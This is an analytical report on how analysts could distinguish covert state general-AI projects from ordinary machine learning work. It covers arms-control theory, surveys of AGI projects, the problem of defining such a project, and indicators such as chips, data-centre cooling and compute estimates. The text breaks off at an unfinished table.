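# Telling covert general-AI projects apart from ordinary machine learning work

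## Why covert general-AI work looks like ordinary machine learning

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. To build software that finds tumours in hospital scans, for example, a programmer collects thousands of scans that doctors have labelled, and a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels. This adjustment is called training, and running the finished model on a new scan is called inference. Both consist of simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times. AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), are suited to doing many of these calculations at once. Specialists measure the size of a training effort by counting the arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

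General AI is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including new ones, with little human direction. Definitions vary, and METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a group that tests AI models, reserves the term for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all openly said that they intend to build general AI. A general-AI project is covert if its backers deliberately hide its existence, purpose or scale from other states. Ordinary machine learning work is everything else that people do with the same tools, whether commercial, academic, confidential or narrowly military.

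Suppose three customers rent chips from the same cloud company. One is a hospital-imaging group training a model to find tumours. Another is an advertising firm training a model to predict which advertisements people will click. The third is registered as a software consultancy but is secretly training a model that it hopes will grow into general AI. All three rent the same machines by the hour and install much the same free software. They load their data, let the training run for days or weeks, save the result as a file and test it. The projects differ in their data, the size of the model and what the staff intend, but an outside observer can't see any of these. The secret project may well rent more chips for longer, but so will the advertising firm in the month when it rebuilds its whole system.

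A team secretly building general AI would also very likely train its model in the same two stages as a company building a customer-service assistant. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) describes these stages for foundation models, the large models that serve as a base for many different products. In pre-training, the model learns broad knowledge from a vast body of text or images, for instance by repeatedly predicting the next word. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller, more targeted dataset to make it more useful in general or better at one job.

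An indicator is an observable fact, such as an unusually large chip order, that an intelligence analyst takes as evidence for or against a covert general-AI project. She makes a false positive, or false alarm, when she mistakes an ordinary project like the advertising firm's for a covert one, and a false negative when she misses a covert project like the consultancy's. The base rate is the share of all the projects under watch that are covert general-AI projects, and it is presumably tiny. An indicator's likelihood ratio is how often it appears in covert general-AI projects divided by how often it appears in ordinary ones. If the ratio is close to one, the indicator is nearly useless, however sinister it looks, because ordinary projects show it about as often.

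### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain why states manage to limit some military technologies but not others. Nearly all technology is "dual use" to some degree, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and this includes every weapon that a modern arms control treaty limits. The usual explanation, that dual-use technologies are the difficult ones to limit, therefore explains very little. The paper instead uses two properties that vary from one technology to the next.

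Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. Nobody mistakes a battleship for a cargo vessel, whereas many military drones look just like civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical properties: whether the military version differs in size, shape or emissions.
- Development pathway: whether the two versions need different equipment and methods to make.
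- Deployment patterns: whether their owners station and use them differently.
- Speed of conversion: how fast an owner could turn the civilian version into the military one. A slow conversion gives others time to notice.

Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated the technology is, the more inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. Visiting a drone factory may teach them a good deal about all of the host's drones and its export industry, whereas they would learn little about the host's tanks from a nuclear power station.

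Technologies fall into four groups, depending on whether their military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish and how widely they are used. Long-range missiles since 1970 are easy to distinguish and have few uses, and the superpowers reached several agreements about them. Warships are also easy to distinguish, but the technology behind them is used everywhere, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspection clauses and left checking to each country's own intelligence service. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, but the industry is separate enough from others that states could tolerate intrusive inspections. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", states need intrusive inspections but cannot tolerate them.

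Their evidence is a data set of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms since the industrial revolution. Some changed character over time, so the set contains 29 episodes. Five of these fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only one of the five produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification mechanism. Of the 29 episodes, they count 23 as strong support for their theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

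That record may be a little too good, because the same two people graded both the technologies and the outcomes, and they rated each property only "high" or "low". The dead zone rests on five cases. One of them, motor vehicles, has no recorded attempt at a treaty, so the lack of a treaty there is weak evidence about verification. The theory is best treated as a careful generalisation from history that is more reliable about the mechanism than about the odds.

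### Satellites before and after 1970

Space technology is the clearest example of the mechanism, because it moved from one situation to another while the same two governments were watching each other. The study's online appendix grades satellites on each attribute before and after 1970.

| Attribute | Before 1970 | After 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Orbits and radio signals usually revealed a craft's purpose | Some satellites, such as those of GPS, served military and civilian users at once |
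| Development pathway | Spy satellites shared parts with civilian craft but needed major redesign to hold their cameras steady | Commercial and military development increasingly merged |
| Deployment patterns | Many spy satellites flew over the poles, a path that tended to reveal their job | Far more craft were in orbit, many of them doing several jobs |
| Speed of conversion | Slow: a weather satellite on a fixed orbit could not become a weapon | Fast: a craft able to dock with a satellite could repair it or wreck it |

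In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit. It had no verification provisions, because American officials believed they could use their own intelligence to tell a bomb from a scientific payload. In 1969 an American analyst reported that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft's type from open sources.

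Ten years later that confidence had gone. Both sides wanted to avoid a race in anti-satellite weapons, and they discussed limits in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, but each attempt failed. The Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to include the US Space Shuttle, since a craft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also approach one to destroy it. The Americans refused, and could not devise a way for the Soviets to check that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify because spacecraft built for other missions were inherently capable of attacking satellites. Inspections might have helped, but they risked exposing secrets about American space systems unrelated to the treaty.

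Some historians instead blame the talks' failure on politics, particularly the end of détente. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled over which craft counted as weapons before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that in June of that year the same two governments had signed SALT II, a treaty on missiles that each could recognise from above. Politics surely mattered too, but it cannot easily explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other failed within months.

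Technologies can also become easier to tell apart. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in the 1960s, largely because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open pads. American analysts could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. A grade of "low" therefore describes a technology at a particular time, and engineers can change that grade without meaning to.

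### General AI on the same four attributes

Covert general-AI work has few physical features that set it apart from ordinary machine learning. Chips go into smartphones, games and finance as well as weapons research, as Hickey points out, so owning them doesn't prove that someone is running a covert project. A finished model is a relatively small file, easy to copy and move. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes more broadly that AI is information technology, whose use a bystander cannot see. Missile inspectors had an easier task. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 and allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, but their warheads differed in a way that instruments can measure. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nothing comparable exists for detecting harmful outcomes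 from AI systems in advance. The one exception is size, since the largest training efforts need buildings, electricity and cooling that satellites can pick out.

Projects are harder to tell apart by their development pathway. Hickey rates the distinguishability of the inputs to a foundation model as low for data, very low for algorithms, and low to medium for computing power. He finds that fine-tuning data reveals more about the developers' purpose than pre-training data does. For example, a model fine-tuned on pictures of missile launchers is fairly clearly meant for military use. This helps identify a narrow military project, but a team pursuing general AI may never take so specific a step. A nuclear weapons programme resembles a civilian one for most of its length, but it ends with work on a bomb, which a power station doesn't need. No one has identified an equivalent last step for general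 AI.

When two kinds of work use the same equipment, even an inspector on site may be unable to tell them apart. After the First World War, Allied teams in Germany had orders to separate machinery for general use from machinery for making arms. Many machines did both, and according to the history that Vaynman and Volpe cite, the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway work. An analyst watching a rented data centre from abroad has much less information than those inspectors, who could move freely through a defeated country.

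Deployment patterns are slightly more informative. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) distinguishes commercial general AI, a product or service meant to earn money, from "state-grade" general AI, an instrument of state power. A state-grade project might use a great deal of computing and never offer anything for sale. That would be odd, but the imaging group in the example may also keep its model in-house, as do many firms whose models serve only their own staff. Once the hidden team starts using its model, it will probably run inference in the same large data centres as everyone else.

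Some parts of an ordinary machine learning project can be converted to general-AI work faster than others. The equipment can be converted almost at once. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Converting an existing foundation model also takes little compute, because fine-tuning requires far less than pre-training. But the tumour-finding model cannot be turned into general AI by changing its settings. Its owners would have to start again with much more data and a far larger training run, which takes time and chips. That training run is the slow part of the conversion, so it is when an observer has the best chance of noticing something.

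Hickey grades foundation models as highly integrated because they combine with many other technologies and can do a broad range of tasks. Together, the grades put general AI in or near the dead zone. The main reason to doubt this placement is the scale of the largest training runs.

### Whether the forecast for military AI carries over

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable obstacles. They argue that military systems will probably look like their peaceful counterparts, with any sign of the difference hidden in source code. An inspector would need access to the inner workings to find it, and states will refuse for fear of exposing other forces or commercial products that use similar algorithms. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to persist even after today's uncertainty about the technology fades. They recommend regulating what states do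 with AI instead of what they own, although this means responding only after the damage is done.

They have since restated the view in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). The chapter adds a proposal that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and deliberately make military systems recognisable through watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols. This might help among members, but not with a hidden project, whose owners would leave the watermark off. The US think tank NIPP (2026) is as pessimistic about arms control, but for a different reason. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability that rests on a whole industrial base, so counting and capping, as with missiles, is the wrong approach.

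The forecast is an extrapolation, though, because AI is not among the 24 technologies. The paper also excludes semiconductors and high-performance computers because they are components or means of production, not weapons. A quick grading in the appendix puts both in the dead zone, but the paper warns against treating such cases as further proof, since states never had much reason to limit them. So the history contains no case in which rivals badly wanted to restrain a computing technology and tried.

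Vaynman and Volpe also ask a different question from the analyst's, namely whether two governments can agree on a limit and check it. An analyst watching from outside needs no agreement, so the host's fear of inspectors, one of the two causes of the dead zone, affects her only if she asks to visit. She still faces the full force of the other cause, the difficulty of telling one use of the technology from another. Wide use of the technology also hurts her in a way that the theory does not stress, because every hospital, bank and advertising firm that takes up machine learning adds another innocent project and lowers the base rate of covert ones.

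Vaynman and Volpe separate military from civilian use, and military needs tend to show in the equipment. Warships carry heavy guns and armour, and spy satellites had to hold a camera steady. Hickey gives hardware the best grade in his scheme because weapons are so specialised, and he expects chips for use in the field to favour durability over speed. These signs are absent when the hidden team works inside a civilian company, on software that differs from a commercial assistant mainly in ambition. Because the covert and the ordinary work may both be civilian, the analyst's task is in this respect harder than the one Vaynman and Volpe thought hopeless.

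The counter-argument is that a large enough project would be easy to distinguish, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) take it furthest in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept the forecast for AI in general but make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that such a project would need the very largest data centres, filled with recognisable AI chips, and that the construction would be visible to satellites. It would also be separate from the economy until it succeeded, particularly if the state kept its training machines apart from those running its military AI. The project would therefore be easy to distinguish and little integrated, which is the most favourable of the four situations. They concede in a footnote that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites,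 or if better algorithms reduced the amount of computing required.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that a giant data centre stands out from a hospital's rented chips. It does not help distinguish one giant data centre from another, and the companies that openly pursue general AI need them too. Treaty designers can avoid this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit training by the number of operations, regardless of who does it or why, so inspectors would need only to measure size. According to the paper, the scheme would be technically sufficient today, but new methods of development would weaken it. Without such a treaty, an analyst has to judge a project's purpose, which cannot be determined from its size.

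Daley places the largest computing sites somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, which seems about right. They are heavy industrial installations that draw power and depend on a narrow supply chain, but almost any kind of work could be going on inside them. He defends training computation as a warning sign only for the near term, because reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computing at inference, without a new training run. For now, looking for very large sites narrows the suspects from thousands to the few projects able to train such a model, but most of those will be companies openly doing the same work as the hidden team.

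## Deciding what counts as a covert general-AI project

Suppose two analysts are watching a data centre where a food-delivery company is training a large language model. One counts any training run of that size as a general-AI project, so she reports it. The other counts only attempts to build general AI, and the company wants a better ordering assistant, so he doesn't. They agree on every fact about the site but disagree about whether her report is a false positive. Until they agree on what counts as a general-AI project, they can't agree on a base rate or a false-alarm rate.

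An analyst can define a covert project by something she can't observe directly. Criminal law defines murder partly by intent, which detectives have to infer from other facts. Likewise, an analyst may define a covert project by its purpose and search for it by looking for its chips. She could define general-AI work by what people say they are trying to build, what their models can do, how much computing they use for training, or what research methods they use, and each definition produces a different list of suspected projects.

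### Counting projects by what they say

The two fullest lists of general-AI projects use only public information and rely mainly on stated aims. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects, almost all in the United States or allied countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the search with extra sources, including the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

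To get onto the 2020 list, a project had to call itself a general-AI project or be doing research towards something people consider general AI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to show some activity within three years, such as a new paper or a website update. The update didn't have to show progress, because the research might be private.

Fitzgerald and colleagues' most important rule was to exclude projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind most current machine learning, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build general AI. They did this because there were too many such projects to examine one by one, and including them would have shown only that many people do deep learning. OpenAI and DeepMind made the list because they had announced that aim.

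The rule also excluded 39 projects that described themselves with words like "AGI" but showed little or no work on it. The survey suggests that some were trying to attract attention. Counting all 39 would have raised the total from 72 to 111.

Fitzgerald and colleagues judged intent only by the goals that a project or its staff explicitly stated. They counted 38 projects with humanitarian goals and 26 with intellectual ones, and some projects had both. Only three stated a profit goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. None stated a goal of military advantage. A method that misses the profit motive in companies, which have little reason to hide it, will not find a military motive that a government wants to hide. Fitzgerald and colleagues accept that public statements may be dishonest, and they exclude secret military programmes from their study.

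Fitzgerald and colleagues tried to estimate how many projects were not yet visible. Six of the projects they found in 2020 had apparently existed in 2017 but had no public website until later. Some may have been start-ups in "stealth mode", and others may have been slow to put up a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that about six projects might be similarly invisible in 2020. This inference is reasonable for start-ups, but it is almost no help in estimating hidden state projects, because the count includes only projects that later went public. Even visible projects were easy to miss. By the second survey's count, at least 70 had been active in 2017, so the first survey had found fewer than two-thirds of them, though the ones it missed were mostly small.

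The 2020 survey sorted projects into five size bands, mainly by full-time staff, from about five people or fewer to about 50 or more. The two smallest bands, which run up to about 15 people, held 53 of the 72 projects, and the largest held only four. Some of the smallest projects were one person's hobby. Fitzgerald and colleagues concede that headcount is a poor guide to what a project could achieve, but figures for funding and computing power were often not public.

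An analyst can use a list of projects with the stated aim of building general AI to check whether a suspicious site belongs to one of them, and if so, rule it out. But people running a covert project would not state their aim, so a definition based on stated aims excludes the projects the analyst is trying to find.

### Why a declared aim now separates less

In 2020, few projects at least declared that they aimed to build general AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72, only five of them led from China. They carefully searched seven large technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found no general-AI project at any of them.

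Since then, it has become common for leading companies to announce this aim, including OpenAI and xAI in the United States, Google DeepMind in London and DeepSeek in China. Several Chinese founders went further in July 2026. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), told staff in an internal letter that the company would not pursue short-term income from AI applications and would spend two years on frontier research. Yan Junjie, the founder of its rival MiniMax, pledged to take no salary until his company achieved general AI.

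DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that research on general AI comes before building a consumer platform or maximising revenue. This account is second-hand, because *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (Penghui Li, 2026) relies on a circulating transcript. But it fits a DeepSeek engineer's explanation in November that the company gave away its software for running models in order to bring general AI sooner (Yicai Global, *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*).

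If an analyst had obtained Tang's letter in 2020, it would have pointed to a rare kind of project. In 2026, a newspaper reported the letter within two days, and it differed little from what other founders were saying in public. An analyst therefore learns much less than she once did from finding out that a laboratory's staff want to build general AI.

Official vocabulary has become less helpful too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order gave regulators 60 days to write a legal definition. Specialists reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability, but it may now appear in a federal document about tumour-finding software. A foreign analyst searching for it would find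 many documents about ordinary AI.

Even people who sincerely say they are building general AI may mean different things by it. The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of general AI creates an illusion of consensus about a highly contested idea. Tang's letter describes the goal as "the aggregation of all human intelligence", while OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A laboratory could achieve one without the other.

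Many Chinese developers also have other goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have developers racing "along other axes of progress". The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that are building large language models from scratch. It compares them to the game developer Epic Games, the phone maker Apple and the delivery firm DoorDash. Companies like these have many commercial reasons to want their own language models.

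Declarations of a grand aim should also be discounted somewhat, because they can appeal to investors. Zhipu sold about HK$31.4 billion of new shares two days before Tang's letter, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reports in *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). The letter may still be sincere, and Zhipu could spend the money pursuing that aim. But the 39 empty labels of 2020 had already shown that claiming such an aim can help a business.

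### Capability, computing and method

A definition by capability depends on what the model can do, regardless of what anyone says about it. It would count a success that came by an unexpected route or that nobody intended. The threshold is hard to set, however. METR describes a five-level scale published by Google DeepMind in 2023. The lowest level, "Emerging", means roughly matching an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, and it already included ChatGPT and Gemini. A threshold at that level would count every company that had built a good chatbot, while one at the top level, where a system outperforms every skilled person, would have counted none.

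Some people define general AI by economic results instead, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 per cent. A secret state project might never sell anything, so it could build general AI without meeting either test.

A worse problem is timing, because a capability definition counts a project as a general-AI project only once it works. A state could spend ten years and a fortune on a secret effort that fails, and by this definition it would never have had a covert general-AI project. A rival that had watched the effort would reasonably disagree. The rival also wants warning before the model exists, and could rarely test a hidden model anyway.

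A threshold on training compute, measured in operations, can classify a project earlier and without any guess about motives, which is why the proposed treaty on superintelligence uses one. It would count both the hidden team at the software consultancy and the delivery company once their training runs were large enough, but it would miss a team that had found a method that needed much less compute. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people could develop general AI anywhere with enough talent and "modest computing resources". Anyone who believes that has no reason to use a compute threshold, because the threshold assumes that general AI will come from large training runs.

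An analyst who defines general-AI projects by research method makes the same bet more openly. In 2020 many of the listed projects were working on cognitive architectures, computer models of how a whole mind is organised. Two of the four largest, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were trying to simulate brains. An analyst who had defined general-AI work by these methods would have spent her time on neuroscientists and overlooked a company training ever larger deep-learning models. But she might have noticed a small team with an unusual idea, which a compute threshold would miss. Specialists still disagree about whether general AI needs a new approach or just larger versions of current systems, so an analyst who chose by method today could be just as wrong.

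The most obvious candidate now is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* that Tang calls it a critical path to general AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". When leading companies discuss methods this freely, many others will soon use them.

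Ordinary products also need much of the same work. DeepSeek reportedly prioritizes coding agents, programs that write and test software on their own, because they would improve both its products and its research. An outsider who learned that a team was building coding agents could not tell whether the team wanted them for products or for research.

### General or narrow, open or hidden

None of the four definitions asks whether anyone is hiding anything. Adding that question produces four kinds of project.

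| | Open work | Hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| **General aim** | DeepSeek, which releases its models and says it wants general AI (real) | A secret state effort to build superintelligence (hypothetical) |
| **Narrow aim** | A hospital group's tumour-finding model (realistic) | A classified army model that finds missile launchers in satellite images (realistic) |

The analyst is looking only for hidden work with a general aim. DeepSeek and OpenAI have announced that aim, so they count as ordinary for her purposes, however powerful their models are. Governments don't need an analyst to discover these companies, though they may well worry about them.

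The hypothetical case is plausible. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses how a US government project might work, including its ownership, funding and counterintelligence. It argues that frontier laboratories are so exposed to Chinese espionage that the present situation cannot continue. The proposal is public, but a government that accepted the argument might announce such a project and hide its size, or keep the whole project secret.

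A classified army AI project is the most likely false positive. Its staff have security clearances and don't publish. The state pays for its chips and won't explain what they are for, and the project is hiding something from rival states. An analyst can be right about all the evidence of concealment and still be wrong about the project's aim, which she cannot see. Such projects are probably far more common than secret attempts at general AI. If a country had forty of them and one covert general-AI project, an analyst who detected all forty-one and accused them all of pursuing general AI would be wrong forty times.

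A military connection does little to correct the error. Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections in nine of their 72 projects, using a broad test that counted any funding or collaboration. ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking at Carnegie Mellon University, qualified because its collaborators include air force and army laboratories. Most of the nine were doing basic research. The main exceptions were Cyc, which had done terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and Soar, whose spin-off company advertises military applications. Both projects are open about their general aims, but their military products are narrow, so someone who saw only the contracts would misjudge what the projects were for.

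The opposite mistake, reading a general aim into narrow work, is easy to make. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on brain-like computing and autonomous systems. Neither has a stated interest in general AI, but they write that both "seem to be preliminary steps" towards it, or are at least tangentially related. By that standard, almost any advanced military software programme would be suspect.

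### A working definition

A covert general-AI project is one that meets three conditions. The people directing it aim to build general AI. They, or the government behind them, deliberately hide its existence, purpose or scale from other states. The project has enough computing power, or a promising enough method, to have a realistic chance of succeeding.

The last condition excludes hobbyists. An analyst can judge whether a project meets it by comparing the project with the leading developers that work openly. A secret team with a hundredth of their computing power is not a serious candidate unless it has a method that could make up the difference. The comparison will need revising as methods improve, so the analyst should record the standard she used with her verdict.

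Some projects will still be hard to classify. A company that openly pursues general AI may keep the size of its next training run secret from competitors, which also hides it from foreign governments. This is ordinary commercial secrecy unless someone means to mislead other states, for instance because a ministry has asked the company to understate the figure. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the same models internally that it releases to the public. If it does, outsiders will not have to guess whether it is using unreleased models.

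A ministry might also download someone else's published general model, adapt it on a secret network and use it for translation, planning and intelligence work. This too is ordinary work, because the ministry is not trying to build general AI, even though the model is general and its use is secret. It would stop being ordinary if the ministry began training more capable successors on a serious scale.

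The hardest case to classify is a narrow project that grows. The army's image model might gain the ability to read reports, then to plan operations, then to write its own software, with a sensible military reason for each addition. The project meets the definition once its directors adopt general AI as their goal and obtain the means to pursue it. They may never record that decision, and well-informed people inside the project could honestly disagree about whether the directors had made it.

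## What chips, electricity use and buildings can show

A project that trains a large model needs AI chips, and the chips need electricity, cooling and a building. Outsiders can learn something about all of these from sales records, planning permits and satellite photographs. This evidence helps a great deal in telling a large computing site from a warehouse. It helps less in telling whether a computing site does AI work or ordinary storage and web services, and hardly at all in telling whether the people at an AI site are building general AI or just renting out chips as a commercial cloud.

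| Sign | Computing site or warehouse? | AI site or other data centre? | General AI or commercial cloud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Strong, if the analyst knows where the chips went | Strong | Weak: cloud companies buy enormous numbers |
| Power supply | Fair: factories need substations too | Weak | Very weak |
| Cooling | Strong | Fair: AI chips give off unusual amounts of heat | None |
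| Construction | Fair, until the equipment arrives | Weak | None |

### Estimating a site's size from above

The research group Epoch AI publishes a detailed record of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* estimates that the record covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be between 30 and 79 per cent. It also lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, adds that a building of the same size with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

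Cooling can also help separate AI sites from other data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing land for three zones in October 2023. Only two of the zones later received enough cooling equipment to suggest AI work, so Epoch counts only those. It judged that the first building was operating by June 2025, because it looked complete and coloured smears in the image showed that some fans were turning. An analyst watching from the start would have had about 20 months' notice before the building began operating.

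A large bank of fans outside a data centre is good evidence of AI chips, but a lack of fans doesn't rule them out. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Epoch estimates the number of chips in two steps. The fans show how much heat the building can get rid of, and nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. The first formula therefore gives the power that the computers draw, and the second turns it into chips:

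- Computer power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat
- Number of chips = computer power ÷ (power per chip × allowances for the rest of the server and the network)

Epoch counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, but misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook another type of cooler at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

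The second step is less reliable when the owner is unknown, because Epoch usually infers the type of chip from what the owner has been buying. It expresses computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's performance. Its figures for Horinger work out at about 48,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* implies about 84,000 for Google's chips today and 229,000 for the mix it projects for 2028. By then, an analyst who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could misjudge computing capacity by a factor of nearly five.

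### What size and secrecy leave open

Epoch can estimate the power and chips at the Omaha data centre, but it marks its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Google's search, advertising or cloud-rental business could just as easily be using the computing there. Epoch notes that AI companies' deals to rent computing from cloud companies are often secret for any given site. Researchers who cannot tell who uses a well-documented American data centre will struggle to identify a hidden team renting space in a foreign one.

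The largest sites are now so big that an important training run might take up little of their time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. That puts Colossus 2 at well over a million H100-equivalents. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole site could perform 10²⁶ in about two and a half days. No real run would use every chip that well, but a hidden run of this size could fit within an ordinary commercial schedule without changing how the building looks from above.

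There are also many large sites with no covert project. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 hyperscale and large data centres in 2023, as well as 14 national supercomputing centres. If one of the 633 housed a covert general-AI project, an analyst who picked a site at random would have about a 0.16 per cent chance of finding it. Knowing that the site was large would not help, because all 633 are large.

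Odd behaviour during construction is also weak evidence of a covert project. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but FAS found that parts of the foundations were still missing in an image from earlier that month. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. A false construction report or unauthorised power plants would look alarming in a rival state, but the builder in Ajman probably wanted publicity and xAI was probably in a hurry.

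### Why track chips instead of searching for hidden sites

The signs described so far are useful only once someone has found the site. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres, because even very large centres can look generic and smaller ones may occupy existing buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones, and classes satellite images among the less robust supplements to its main methods.

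Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend concentrating on the chips themselves, for three reasons.

A state could probably hide the sites used for a covert project. Developers are learning to spread one training run across several places, so a run that needs 100,000 chips might use 20 clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had capacity for more than 10 MW. Spreading the work would cost more, but Scher and Thiergart argue that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford, say, an extra 30 per cent.

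Their second reason is that chips are closer to the activity that other states worry about. Most data centres contain few or no AI chips, and some run a government's classified networks. A search for buildings would therefore require access to many sensitive places that have nothing to do with AI.

Thirdly, few companies can make advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant factories, which are much easier to watch than every large building in a country. Outsiders can also use this narrow supply chain to estimate the maximum number of chips a state could have. Epoch AI, for example, calculates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much specialised memory as China could supply.

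These arguments are convincing about finding computing power, but Scher and Thiergart assume a treaty under which inspectors could count chips and install cameras. An analyst without a treaty has to work from trade data and company accounts, which reveal less about resale and smuggling. If 5,000 chips disappear from the records, she has learned something no satellite would have shown. But a missing shipment looks the same whether the buyer is a covert laboratory or a cloud company avoiding export controls. Scher and Thiergart favour watching construction as well as chips.

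### How many chips a hidden run needs

Suppose a covert team wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in proposed AI rules. The calculation rests on three assumptions:

- Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, well below the theoretical maximum for an H100.
- The run lasts 90 days without interruption, or about 7.8 million seconds.
- Each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the servers and cooling.

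One chip would then do about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations over the run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,000 chips, which would draw about 45 MW. The power assumption is reasonable for H100s, since Scher and Thiergart's figures imply 1.2 kW each. With Huawei's chips, the computers alone would need about 67 MW at the efficiency Epoch estimates for Horinger.

Even this site would be inconspicuous by current standards. Epoch warns that it may miss data centres below 100 MW, and this one is smaller than that. A team willing to train for a year could use a still smaller site, with about 7,900 chips and 11 MW of power.

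Better algorithms reduce the requirement further, but estimates of how fast they improve vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a gain of about sixfold a year, while Scher and Thiergart used an older figure of threefold. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the methods and datasets published in each year from 2019 to 2025, then gave them fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

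| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips for the same result two years later | Power |
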